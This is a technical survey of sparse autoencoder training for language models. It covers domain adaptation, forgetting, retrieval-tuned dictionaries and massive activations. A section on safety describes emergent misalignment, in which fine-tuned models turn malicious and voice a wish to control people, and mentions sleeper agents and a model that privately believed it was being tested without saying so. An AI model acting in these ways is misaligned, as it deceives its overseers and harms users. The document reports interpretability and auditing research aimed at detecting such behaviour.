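Adding latents to the general dictionary and training only those latents should do almost the same thing as training a residual dictionary. If the old latents are frozen and the new ones contribute $\hat{e}$, then

$$\|x - (\hat{x} + \hat{e})\|^2 = \|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

so the two methods minimise the same squared error. A difference arises in TopK-style SAEs, where old and new latents in one dictionary compete for a limited number of places. A separate residual dictionary has its own limit, so its latents never displace the old ones.

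Koriagin and colleagues compared both methods with full fine-tuning on the Qwen dictionary. They also tried stitching, in which they fine-tuned the whole dictionary, picked the 1,024 latents that had changed most, and put those into the original.

| Method | General text: explained variance | General text: L0 | UN debates: explained variance | UN debates: L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 71.9% | 50 | 69.3% | 56 |
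| Residual dictionary | 71.9% | 50 | 77.4% | 61 |
| New latents, random start | 71.6% | 52 | 77.4% | 64 |
| Stitching | 71.9% | 50 | 70.3% | 57 |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.5% | 81 | 85.0% | 50 |

Adding new latents to the same dictionary matched the residual dictionary on UN debates and beat it by 1.0 point on chemistry and 1.6 points on Russian. It also used more latents per token, 71 compared with 62 on Russian. So the main benefit seems to come from freezing the old latents and training new ones on domain text. Keeping the new latents in a separate dictionary makes the result a little sparser and lets researchers add or remove a domain without retraining.

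### Forgetting

Full fine-tuning gave by far the best reconstruction of UN debates, but it lowered explained variance on general text by 20 points. Fine-tuning on chemistry lowered it to 44.8%, and fine-tuning on Russian lowered it to 51.7%. The dictionary also became less sparse, with more latents firing on general text.

Fine-tuning on UN debates does not preserve the general concepts, because the training text no longer contains them. The reconstruction error does not directly change a latent that never fires on the debates, so that latent could stay as it was. But many latents fire on both general text and the debates, and fine-tuning adjusts those to fit the debates alone.

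Residual dictionaries avoid this problem but capture less of the domain. For Qwen, they achieved about half of fine-tuning's gain in explained variance on UN debates and chemistry, and about 70% on Russian. Letting more residual latents fire did not close the gap. Raising K from 5 to 50 increased explained variance on UN debates only from 77.4% to 79.8%, while L0 rose from 61 to 106. Fine-tuning retains an advantage because it can adjust every latent in the dictionary.

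Fine-tuning for less time or mixing in general text should reduce forgetting. Koriagin and colleagues tried several such variants, but the residual dictionary still balanced performance on domain text and general text better. It also needed no general text during adaptation.

An undertrained residual dictionary can also damage general performance. With fewer than 100 million training tokens, it reduced explained variance on general text by up to 31%, because its latents were still poorly defined and presumably fired where they should not. The effect had nearly disappeared by 200 million tokens. Drori trained residual dictionaries on at most 10 million tokens of each subject and didn't report how they affected predictions on web text. With a dictionary trained on so few tokens, it is safer to check that effect or to switch the dictionary off outside the domain.

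### Whether the amount of text explains the difference

Fine-tuning barely changed Drori's dictionary but drastically changed the one for Qwen. The most obvious explanation is the amount of text. The Qwen dictionary was fine-tuned on a billion tokens, 100 to 1,000 times as much as the set of textbooks used for Drori's, which at the same batch size also allows proportionally more updates.

A short fine-tuning run can be enough to repair an SAE's reconstruction. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* fine-tuned an SAE for the base version of Mistral 7B on 5 million activations from the chat version. The fine-tuned SAE then reconstructed about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million, with fewer latents firing. Both SAEs used text from the Pile, so this experiment changed the model rather than the domain, and much of the improvement was on a few unusually large activations.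 The paper did not check whether the latents were equally interpretable.

The latents' directions may take much longer to change. In the toy experiments in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), reconstruction error fell sharply within a few thousand updates, while the directions rotated very slowly toward the true features. Those SAEs started from random weights, but a similar pattern during fine-tuning would explain Drori's result.

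When Smith and colleagues reset some of a dictionary's latents before fine-tuning it on chat data, its automated interpretability scores fell. They suggest the fine-tuning was too short for the new latents to catch up with the ones they replaced.

However, training on more text does not guarantee new concepts. Stitching the 1,024 latents that had changed most after a billion tokens into the original dictionary captured only 6–13% of the gain from full fine-tuning, depending on the domain. Those latents also resembled latents in the original dictionary more closely than the residual latents did. This suggests that much of the improvement again came from many small adjustments. Alternatively, several thousand latents may have changed a lot and work well only together, so moving just 1,024 of them would lose most of the benefit.

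The two studies also used different language models, SAE types, domains and measurements. Drori examined what the latents represented but did not test reconstruction on web text, while Koriagin and colleagues measured forgetting but did not label the fully fine-tuned latents. The amount of text probably explains much of the difference in forgetting, but it's unclear whether Drori's latents would have gained new meanings with a hundred times as much text. One way to find out would be to save copies of one dictionary after 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens, and label latents from each.

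Fine-tuning can produce new latents. In Galichin and colleagues' reasoning experiment, a dictionary fine-tuned on reasoning traces gained about half of the 46 latents they had identified in another dictionary. Keeping the meanings of existing latents is also sometimes useful. McDougall and colleagues initialized Gemma Scope 2's chat-model dictionaries from the pretrained-model ones, partly so that researchers could compare the two directly.

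### Finding domain text with a few examples

Drori and Koriagin's group started with a large body of domain text, but for many subjects a researcher has only a handful of examples. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) use such examples to retrieve similar passages from a large corpus, then fine-tune a general dictionary on those passages.

Muhamed and colleagues fine-tune the original latents of a single dictionary and call the result a specialized sparse autoencoder, or SSAE. Drori uses the same abbreviation for a different method, which adds a second, residual dictionary alongside a frozen one.

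Muhamed and colleagues compared several ways to choose the text:

- **BM25** ranks documents by the words they share with the seed, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for document length.
- **Dense retrieval** uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector, then picks documents whose vectors are close to the seed's. It can find related passages that use different words.
- **TracIn** estimates how much training on a passage would help the SAE reconstruct the seed.

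If $z$ is a candidate passage and $z'$ is the seed, the TracIn score is

$$\nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(z')$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the SAE's loss with respect to its weights. A small training step on $z$ moves the weights in the direction $-\nabla L(z)$, so it lowers the loss on $z'$ by roughly the step size times this score. Computing gradients for a whole corpus is expensive, so the researchers first used BM25 or dense retrieval to narrow the corpus to 1% and then ranked only that part.

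For physics, they began with 9,200 tokens from arXiv papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText. They fine-tuned a dictionary with 16,384 latents for the same layer of Gemma 2B that Drori used. Since this dictionary was originally trained on OpenWebText, retrieval mainly made physics text more common rather than adding a new source of text.

As a control, they fine-tuned the same dictionary on ordinary OpenWebText. They then compared the language model's perplexity on other physics papers with each dictionary's reconstruction in place, at an L0 of 60 to 140 and averaged over three seeds. Both versions of TracIn did best, followed by dense retrieval, BM25 and the control. Dense retrieval alone, which is simpler, was nearly as good as dense retrieval with TracIn.

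They repeated the test on physics questions and answers, which have a different format. BM25 and repeated training on the seed examples both did much worse there. The dictionaries had probably adapted to the wording and layout of arXiv papers as well as to physics. Dense retrieval again did better than BM25 in a similar experiment on toxic text, with a seed of about 4,000 tokens.

To look for rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten output tokens that each latent's direction promotes most. They then measured what share of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. With dense retrieval, the lists covered many more of the rare tokens, including physics terms, than the control's lists did.

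This seems to conflict with Drori's finding that fine-tuning on a similar amount of text produced no new latents. But the token lists depend only on decoder directions, and Drori found that decoders changed more than encoders. A latent whose decoder direction rotated slightly could promote a new physics term while still firing on the same passages. Consistent with this, the retrieval-tuned latents were no easier to describe automatically than the control's. A token on one of these lists is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has a latent for the concept it names.

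### A loss that favours hard examples

Even within physics text, an average loss gives most weight to common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues also tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the examples that the SAE reconstructs worst:

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i}\right)$$

$L_i$ is the usual SAE loss on example $i$, $N$ is the number of examples in the batch, and $t$ sets the amount of tilt. The formula approaches the average loss in the batch as $t$ approaches zero, and the largest loss as $t$ grows.

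Take two examples, a common one with a loss of 1 and a rare one with a loss of 3. The average is 2. With $t = 1$, the tilted loss is

$$\log\frac{e^1 + e^3}{2} \approx 2.43$$

and with $t = 10$ it is about 2.93. The effect on training is clearer from the weight that each example gets in the gradient:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{tL_i}}{\sum_j e^{tL_j}}$$

At $t = 1$, the rare example gets 88% of the weight instead of half. At $t = 10$, it gets nearly all of it.

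Muhamed and colleagues used much larger tilts of 500 and a billion. At a tilt of 500, an example whose loss is only 0.01 higher gets about 150 times the weight. At a billion, each update depends almost entirely on the example with the highest loss in the batch. That example may contain a rare concept, but it may instead have an unusually large activation, since squared error grows with the activation's size.

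On physics text, tilting increased the proportion of covered tokens that were rare even further. The tilted latents also fired more broadly and had more accurate automated descriptions than ordinary retrieval-tuned latents or the control. The researchers describe a trade-off in which a tilted dictionary detects more rare concepts but gives less precise control over each one. Perplexity was similar to the untilted version's only within a certain range of L0, about 85 to 100 for physics, and reconstruction was worse outside that range. Large exponents can also make training slower and numerically unstable.

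### Removing gender from a classifier

Muhamed and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies, to test whether retrieval-tuned latents were useful. They trained a classifier on activations from Pythia 70M to tell professors from nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They tested it on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

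SHIFT tries to repair such a classifier by finding the latents that influence it and turning off the irrelevant ones. Normally a person decides which latents are irrelevant, but here the researchers ranked latents by their effect on gender predictions for the balanced data and used profession accuracy on a development set to decide how many to turn off. This makes the test less realistic, because SHIFT is meant for cases without balanced labels.

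They used dense retrieval, seeded with five biographies, to collect 8 million tokens from the Pile, and fine-tuned dictionaries throughout the model. The table includes an optional last step, in which they retrained the classifier on the original biased data after turning off the latents. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
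|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| General dictionary | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Retrieval-tuned dictionary | 90.2% | 53.4% | 88.5% |
| General dictionary, retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Retrieval-tuned dictionary, retrained | 93.4% | 51.9% | 89.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy should be near 50%, the result of guessing. Without retraining the classifier, the retrieval-tuned dictionary raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. With retraining, its advantage shrank to 0.5 points, so someone who can retrain the classifier would gain little from adapting the dictionary.

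A larger advantage remained when the researchers cut every general dictionary to its first 4,096 latents, an eighth of the original width. After retraining, worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with the reduced general dictionaries and 88.5% when the researchers also fine-tuned them on retrieved text. Adaptation may therefore matter most when the general dictionary lacks relevant latents. But removing seven eighths of a trained dictionary badly damages it, and fine-tuning on any text might repair the damage. Fine-tuning on 8 million random tokens of the Pile would have tested this.

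The same control would help interpret the main result. On these biographies, 908 latents in the retrieval-tuned dictionaries fired above a low threshold, compared with 602 in the general ones. The extra latents could represent relevant concepts, or the retrieval-tuned dictionaries could be less sparse, giving SHIFT more latents to turn off.

### Choosing a method

None of these studies compares all the methods on the same model and text. A team that has not yet trained its general dictionary could also include more domain text in the original mixture, an option that Drori did not test. For a team that already has one, the evidence suggests these trade-offs:

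| Method | What it needs | Main gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the whole dictionary | Domain text | Best reconstruction of the domain; latents keep their numbers | Few new meanings after short training; forgetting after long training |
| Train a small dictionary from scratch | Domain text | Good reconstruction with few latents | Spends latents on common features that the general dictionary already has |
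| Train a residual dictionary | A frozen general dictionary and preferably over 100 million domain tokens | Rarer and newer latents; little effect on general text | Harms general text if undertrained; reconstructs the domain less well than full fine-tuning |
| Add latents to the same dictionary | A frozen set of old latents and domain text | About the same reconstruction as a residual dictionary | Old and new latents compete; L0 is slightly higher |
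| Fine-tune on retrieved text | A few good examples and a large corpus | Works without a ready-made domain corpus | Can inherit the seed's biases or format; old latents may keep their meanings |
| Use a tilted loss on retrieved text | The same, with careful control of L0 | Covers more rare tokens; latents are easier to describe | Broader latents; a few extreme activations may dominate training |

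## Adding safety-relevant text to find safety-relevant features

Safety researchers often want latents for concepts that rarely appear in ordinary text, such as the details of a weapon or a model's intention to deceive. If they know the subject in advance, they can add text about it to the SAE's training data, as other teams have done for chemistry or physics.

### Few latents for biological weapons

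In September 2024, Anthropic reported searching for latents specific to biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet. Even the largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, had few. The most relevant latents covered materials for dangerous or illegal products in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. The researchers then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the SAE's training mixture. Afterwards, the latents that best predicted harmful prompts fired on much narrower topics related to biological weapons.

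This fits the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet that a concept had to appear roughly once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance of getting a latent in the largest dictionary. If a narrow concept appears once in a thousand tokens of the synthetic text, that text needs to make up only about 0.01% of the mixture to reach that frequency. Widening the dictionary would take far more computing power. The researchers think covering every feature in a layer might take more than anyone can currently put into pretraining.

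The report is only a few paragraphs long, and Anthropic asked readers to treat it like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. It doesn't give the number of relevant latents before and after the change, or the share of synthetic text in the mixture. It also has no control for the random seed, though chance would be unlikely to produce several new latents on the subject the researchers had just added. The researchers also didn't measure which other concepts lost their latents.

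The new latents may reflect only patterns in the added text, rather than something Claude 3 Sonnet uses. In the sleeper-agent experiment, text about a behaviour produced related latents even in a model that had never learned the behaviour. This distinction may not matter for filtering prompts, since a latent only has to fire on the right text, but it matters much more for learning what the model is planning.

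### Detecting harmful prompts

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested the use of latents for filtering in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained linear classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons, using either latents or raw activations from the middle layer. They studied an 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, with a dictionary of a million latents for Sonnet. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on other synthetic sets and one set written by people.

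Using speaker tags consistently improved the latent-based classifiers, and oversampling biology text in the SAE's training data improved them further on every test set except the human-written one. That exception is important because a deployed filter would have to handle prompts from real people.

The result also depended on how the researchers reduced each latent's values, one per token, to a single number for the classifier. They used either the value at the last token or the highest value anywhere in the prompt. With the highest value, latents did as well as raw activations or better on the synthetic sets. On the human-written set, the last-token value worked better. Taking the highest value gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, and Bricken and colleagues suspect that this made it easier to overfit to the synthetic data.

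The latent-based classifier outperformed the one based on raw activations most clearly on prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in formats such as base64. Its AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. This means it ranked a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one 4% of the time instead of 10%. The gap was smaller on the original prompts. This may be because some latents represent a concept in any language, so a classifier that relies on them is less affected by the change of format.

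The dictionary behind the 0.96 score was trained on a mixture that was 90% biology text, so it is close to a domain dictionary. Concepts found only in the other text would have appeared a tenth as often as in a mixture without biology. The comparison with raw activations also doesn't show how much the added text contributed to the score. The translated prompts were still synthetic, so the result doesn't establish whether the new latents help with human writing. By contrast, in Google DeepMind's test of harmful intent, a linear probe on raw activations did better on unfamiliar requests, even though chat data had improved the latents.

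Bricken and colleagues call raw activations a strong baseline and suggest they may be preferable when accuracy matters most. In Claude 3 Sonnet, raw activations slightly outperformed latents on the human-written prompts. Where latents did worse, adding information from the SAE's reconstruction error closed the gap.

Classifiers trained on the error alone did about as well as those trained on latents or raw activations. The researchers' explanation is that the sparsity penalty makes latents fire a little too weakly, which leaves a small part of each concept's vector in the error. A classifier can use that part to detect a concept even when the dictionary already has a good latent for it, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the dictionary missed the relevant concepts.

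The main advantage of latents for this task is that they are easier to inspect. The researchers also trained decision trees, which sort prompts by checking one input at a time. The trees did better with latents than with raw activations, but worse than the linear classifiers. A simplified tree used three latents, each for a different aspect of dangerous pathogens, so a person could follow every decision.

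### The style of synthetic text

Bricken and colleagues inspected the latents that mattered most to their classifier and found that it had learned to rely on a quirk of their synthetic data. One of these latents fired on instructions about academic formatting, which have nothing to do with whether a prompt is harmful. It was active on 10–15% of the prompts in three synthetic sets, mostly on prompts that shared a label. Removing the latent and retraining the classifier hurt performance on those sets but made no difference on the human-written set.

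That experiment concerns the classifier's data, but synthetic text could also affect the dictionary. An SAE tends to merge concepts that always appear together. If nearly all the text about a dangerous subject comes from one language model and has the same style, the SAE may learn one latent for the subject and the style combined.

Suppose the subject and the style each add a vector of length 10, at right angles to each other, and the penalty coefficient is 4. A merged latent points halfway between them. If its encoder uses the same direction, the latent fires as follows:

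| Text | Strength in the merged direction | Latent activity |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, on the dangerous subject | 14.1 | 12.1 |
| Human-written, on the dangerous subject | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| Synthetic, on a harmless subject | 7.1 | 5.1 |

The latent would appear to work very well on synthetic examples of the dangerous subject, but it would respond equally to a dangerous prompt written by a person and a harmless one in the synthetic style. This could explain why oversampling didn't help on the human-written set, but so could overfitting by the classifier.

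Researchers could reduce the problem by having several models write the text in different styles, and by adding harmless text in each style. The subject and the style would then often appear without each other, so the SAE would be more likely to learn separate features for them. Human-written text on the subject would also help, where it exists and is safe to collect.

### Latents for misaligned personas

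Auditing a model is harder than building a filter, because the auditor may not know what is wrong with the model. Researchers have practised auditing on models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples causes much broader misbehaviour. A model trained to write insecure code or give bad medical advice may start to produce text expressing a wish to control people.

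*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used an SAE trained only on pretraining text to look for the cause of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, because the researchers expected the relevant features to have formed during pretraining. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. On 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, they measured how much more active each of the SAE's 2.1 million latents became after fine-tuning.

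The researchers steered GPT-4o with each of 1,000 latents, mainly those with the largest increases. Ten of them strongly controlled misaligned behaviour. The most effective represented a toxic persona. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. It was active in every misaligned model they examined, and its activity sometimes showed that a training procedure was causing misalignment before this was visible in the model's answers.

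Broad text was therefore enough to find some safety-relevant latents, at least in a very wide dictionary. But the ranking only includes latents that exist, so it would miss any feature that the fine-tuning strengthened but the dictionary had no latent for. The refusal experiment on Qwen 1.5 shows that this can happen, since a dictionary trained on web text had no single latent close to the refusal direction.

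*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) repeats much of the study on two smaller models, as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Its SAEs used a different mixture of text:

| | GPT-4o study | Open-model study |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from | Base version of GPT-4o | Chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B |
| Pretraining text | All | About 70% |
| Chat text | None added | About 30% |
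| Text showing misaligned behaviour | None added | About 0.5% |
| Latents | 2.1 million | 131,072 |
| Training tokens | 136 billion | 500 million |

The researchers fine-tuned each chat model on bad medical advice and subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's:

$$\delta = \bar{x}_{tuned} - \bar{x}_{original}$$

They recorded these activations at the last token before the reply, then ranked the latents by the cosine similarity of their directions to $\delta$. They inspected the top 200 and picked ten in each model that seemed related to misalignment. One latent in Llama fired on requests to play an evil character without restrictions, and one in Qwen fired on descriptions of fictional villains.

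A high rank is weak evidence by itself. The ten latents in Llama had cosine similarities with $\delta$ of 0.08 to 0.13, while the closest of 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have one of about 0.07. Many of the latents related to misalignment also became more active in a model trained on good medical advice, though usually less so. An auditor who saw these latents become more active would need to compare the model with one fine-tuned on harmless data.

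The causal tests are more convincing. When the researchers set the ten latents to zero at a single layer, the fine-tuned models gave significantly fewer misaligned answers and remained coherent. Some misaligned answers persisted, so these latents don't account for the whole effect. The rankings were also fairly stable, with three fine-tuning runs on Llama sharing 145 of their top 200 latents, including all ten. All three runs used the same dictionary, so they don't show whether a new SAE would learn the same latents.

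### Whether the 0.5% mattered

The misaligned text was about 2.5 million training tokens from collections of insecure code and bad medical advice. To see whether it helped, the researchers trained three more SAEs on the same layer of Llama. One used the same proportions of pretraining and chat text without the misaligned examples, another used only chat text, and the third used only pretraining text. They then compared how strongly the top latents from each SAE influenced the model's answers to 32 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option.

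Chat text revealed the relevant latents well even without the misaligned examples, while pretraining text alone revealed substantially fewer. So the study gives no evidence that the 0.5% of misaligned examples was necessary, and some evidence that chat text was more important. The researchers call the comparison preliminary. They trained one SAE on each mixture, and a latent that only made the model choose the letter A more often could score well on the questions.

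The chat data probably explains this, because it already contains many attempts to make a chatbot play a character without rules, and several of the ten latents fired most strongly on such prompts. Insecure code and bad medical advice contain few villains, so adding them would do less to make a villain persona common. Google DeepMind similarly saw no clear improvement when it added its classifier's training requests to chat data.

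Chat text may also have helped because the researchers measured $\delta$ at a token in the chat template just before the reply. Ordinary web pages have no such position, so an SAE trained on pretraining text alone may have reconstructed activations there badly, regardless of what it had learned about personas.

The two persona studies' results are compatible if width can partly make up for a lack of chat text. OpenAI's dictionary was 16 times as wide and trained on over 200 times as many tokens, so it could learn much rarer concepts. Pretraining text also contains fictional villains and toxic speech. But the studies used different language models and different ways of ranking latents, and neither varied the width and the text together.

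### Knowing what to look for

Adding text to find a concept requires someone to suspect the concept first. Anthropic knew that it was looking for biological weapons. An auditor looking for a hidden goal can't generate examples of it without knowing what it is, and auditors most need to find the goals that nobody has thought of.

For known dangers, the circularity does little harm, but a probe on raw activations takes much less work than an SAE and often classifies better. Researchers can train the probe on the same text they would add to the SAE's training data, once they have labelled it. An SAE is worth the extra effort mainly if they want to understand the classifier's decisions or hope to find related concepts for which they have no labels.

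The objection is weaker when the added text is broad. The open-model researchers included chat data because they suspected that misalignment was tied to the model's persona as an assistant, but they didn't need to predict which personas they would find. A mixture of conversations, role-play, code and many kinds of misconduct could help with problems that nobody had listed, although each added subject would compete for latents.

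An auditor who has the data used to fine-tune a suspect model could also add that data to the autoencoder's training set, even without knowing what the model learned from it. Anthropic did something close to this with sleeper agents. It would not help with behaviour the model learned in some other way.

Targeted text also makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor adds thousands of stories about sabotage, the SAE will probably learn a latent for sabotage whether or not the model has any tendency toward it, so the latent's existence isn't evidence of the model's intentions. The evidence would be stronger if the latent fired during the model's own work when nobody had mentioned sabotage, and if turning it down changed the model's behavior.

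### SAEs in audits in late 2026

Two of the companies that did the most to develop SAEs have since changed their priorities. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of models and now prefers to work directly on safety problems and measure progress with experiments.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team long aimed to break models completely into interpretable parts, but now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Another is that Anthropic increasingly needs to investigate why a model misbehaved.

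SAEs remain in use. In June 2026, Anthropic published work from its fellowship programme on SAEs that average activations over a turn of conversation. OpenAI has continued to use SAEs to study emergent misalignment. Its *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* finds latents with the opposite effect to the misaligned personas. Several relate to answering questions or giving advice, and turning them up makes misaligned models behave better. Another OpenAI post traces misaligned behaviour to latents with labels such as "hacker" and "immoral", and uses steering to check their effects.

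Some newer auditing tools have no fixed dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used this method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with this tool outperformed the baselines, sometimes without access to the model's training data.

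A description can combine ordinary words, so a rare concept doesn't need its own latent for an auditor to see it. But the two copies still learn from activations on some body of text, and they may describe activations less accurately on text unlike it.

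## Special tokens and positions with very large activations

Researchers have to choose which tokens to train the SAE on, as well as which text. In many language models, a few tokens in each passage, usually including the first, have activations far larger than the rest. These tokens carry little information about the text, but they can dominate the SAE's loss and scores.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

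A language model moves information between tokens with attention heads. At each token, a head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, then mixes information from them in those proportions. The weights must add up to one, so even when no token has information useful to the head, the weight has to go somewhere, often to the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao et al., 2023) named such tokens attention sinks. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) connected them with massive activations, which are a few enormous numbers in a token's activation that barely depend on the input.

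*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how these very large values arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early steps of the network add them to a few entries of the activation, the middle layers pass them along, and the last layers cancel them. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, they appear in layer 7 and disappear in layers 35 and 36. Researchers often train SAEs on the layers in between. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that these massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), a token develops them once a single entry of its activation passes a threshold.

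The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention step is the same calculation in every passage. This calculation turns the activation toward a direction that the network then amplifies. When Sun and colleagues put each token in Qwen3 8B's vocabulary in first position, 99.93% developed massive activations. Periods and line breaks sometimes develop them too, because they attend unusually strongly to themselves in early attention heads.

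Models don't need massive activations to work well. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, normalising the output of each step as well as its input cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. The changed model predicted text slightly better and had almost as many attention sinks. Adding certain gates to the attention heads nearly eliminated massive activations, so how much they disturb an SAE depends on the language model's design.

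### How a few tokens dominate the loss

As an illustration, suppose the first token's activation is 100 times as long as the others, which all have length one. In a window of $n$ tokens, its share of the summed squared length is

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + (n-1)}$$

If the first token's activation is 100 times as long as each of the others, it accounts for about 91% of the total squared length in a 1,024-token window and 99% in a 128-token window. An SAE error of just 1% of the first token's length then adds as much squared error as missing an ordinary activation completely. Training therefore strongly favors fitting the first token precisely.

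Large activations can also distort the scale of the data. Lieberum and colleagues excluded the start token, then multiplied all activations by one fixed number so that their average squared length was one. This let them use similar sparsity settings for different layers. If the start token were included in the illustration, this scaling would shrink ordinary activations to a length of about 0.30 with 1,024-token windows and 0.11 with 128-token windows. A sparsity penalty chosen for activations of length one would then suppress many of the features in ordinary text.

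In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the problem in ten language models using the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most. Massive activations point in nearly the same direction, so PC1 captures most of their variation. In the middle layers, PC1 accounted for 70–99.9% of all variance. As in the illustration, longer windows reduced the problem. For an SAE trained on Pythia 160M, PC1's share was 88% in 128-token windows, 67% in 512-token windows and 33% in 2,049-token windows.

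An SAE usually reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, which inflates its explained variance. If $w$ is PC1's share of the variance, then

$$\text{total unexplained} \approx (1-w) \times \text{unexplained outside PC1}$$

For Qwen2.5 7B, PC1's share of the variance, $w$, was about 99.89%. The SAEs left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, but their overall explained variance was still 99.96%. The 99.7% explained variance of a Gemma Scope 2 SAE on medical prompts may be inflated in the same way.

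Massive activations also affect which latents look important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. A TopK SAE can build PC1 from many different sets of latents whose other components cancel, so each run finds a different set. Removing one latent breaks the cancellation and raises the loss a lot, even though the latent may not represent any concept.

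ReLU SAEs didn't have this problem, with 95–100% of their top 50 latents recurring in every model. Their penalty on latent activity favours latents that point directly along PC1, since these need less activity to reconstruct it. But massive activations explain only a small part of the disagreement between seeds. They involved about 1% of the TopK latents, and removing PC1 hardly changed the fraction of the whole dictionary that matched.

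### Leaving out the start token

The simplest remedy is to run the model normally and leave the beginning-of-sequence token out of SAE training. Delisle and Tan measured how much this reduces PC1's share of the variance, using passages of up to 128 tokens:

| Language model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
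| Llama 3.1 8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, no start token added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Dropping one position solves the problem for GPT-2 and for Llama with its start token, but barely helps for Pythia and Qwen, where other tokens also have massive activations. Without a start token, other tokens in Llama seem to have massive activations instead, so it is better to include the start token and discard its activation than to omit the token.

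For Gemma 2 2B, dropping special tokens removed most of the problem, while dropping the first position left most of it. This may be because padding sometimes came before the text, so the start token was not in the first position. Dropping tokens by identity is safer than dropping them by position.

Running Gemma without a start token also avoids the problem, but *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that this worsens the predictions of every Gemma model it tested. The SAE would then be trained on a model that performs worse than the one people use. Gemma 3 also still has some massive activations without a start token, though they are much smaller.

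### Filtering by norm

Researchers can instead discard any activation whose length, or norm, exceeds a cutoff. This removes large activations wherever they occur. *Qwen-Scope* used such a filter to make training more stable, and found these large activations most often in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, especially on first tokens. The paper does not give its cutoff.

A norm cutoff that works in one layer may fail in another. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on Qwen-Scope's SAEs for Qwen3 8B. At layers 7 and 18, all three removed the same 0.8% of activations, about one token in each 128-token window. At layer 30, the cutoffs of 5 and 10 again removed about 0.8%, but the cutoff of 20 removed nothing.

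An SAE trained with a filter can be very bad at reconstructing the activations excluded from its training. When tested on all tokens together, one of the layer 7 SAEs from Qwen-Scope did slightly worse than guessing the average activation. With the outliers removed, it explained 76% of the variance. When such an SAE is run inside the language model, the original activations should be left in place at the filtered positions.

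### Rescaling each activation

A third option is to divide each activation by its own length, train the SAE on the result and multiply the reconstruction by the original length afterwards. In terms of the original activations, this changes the squared error to

$$\frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\|x\|^2}$$

so that a 1% error costs the same on every token. The fixed scaling factor in Gemma Scope doesn't do this, because it leaves the ratio between the first token and the others unchanged.

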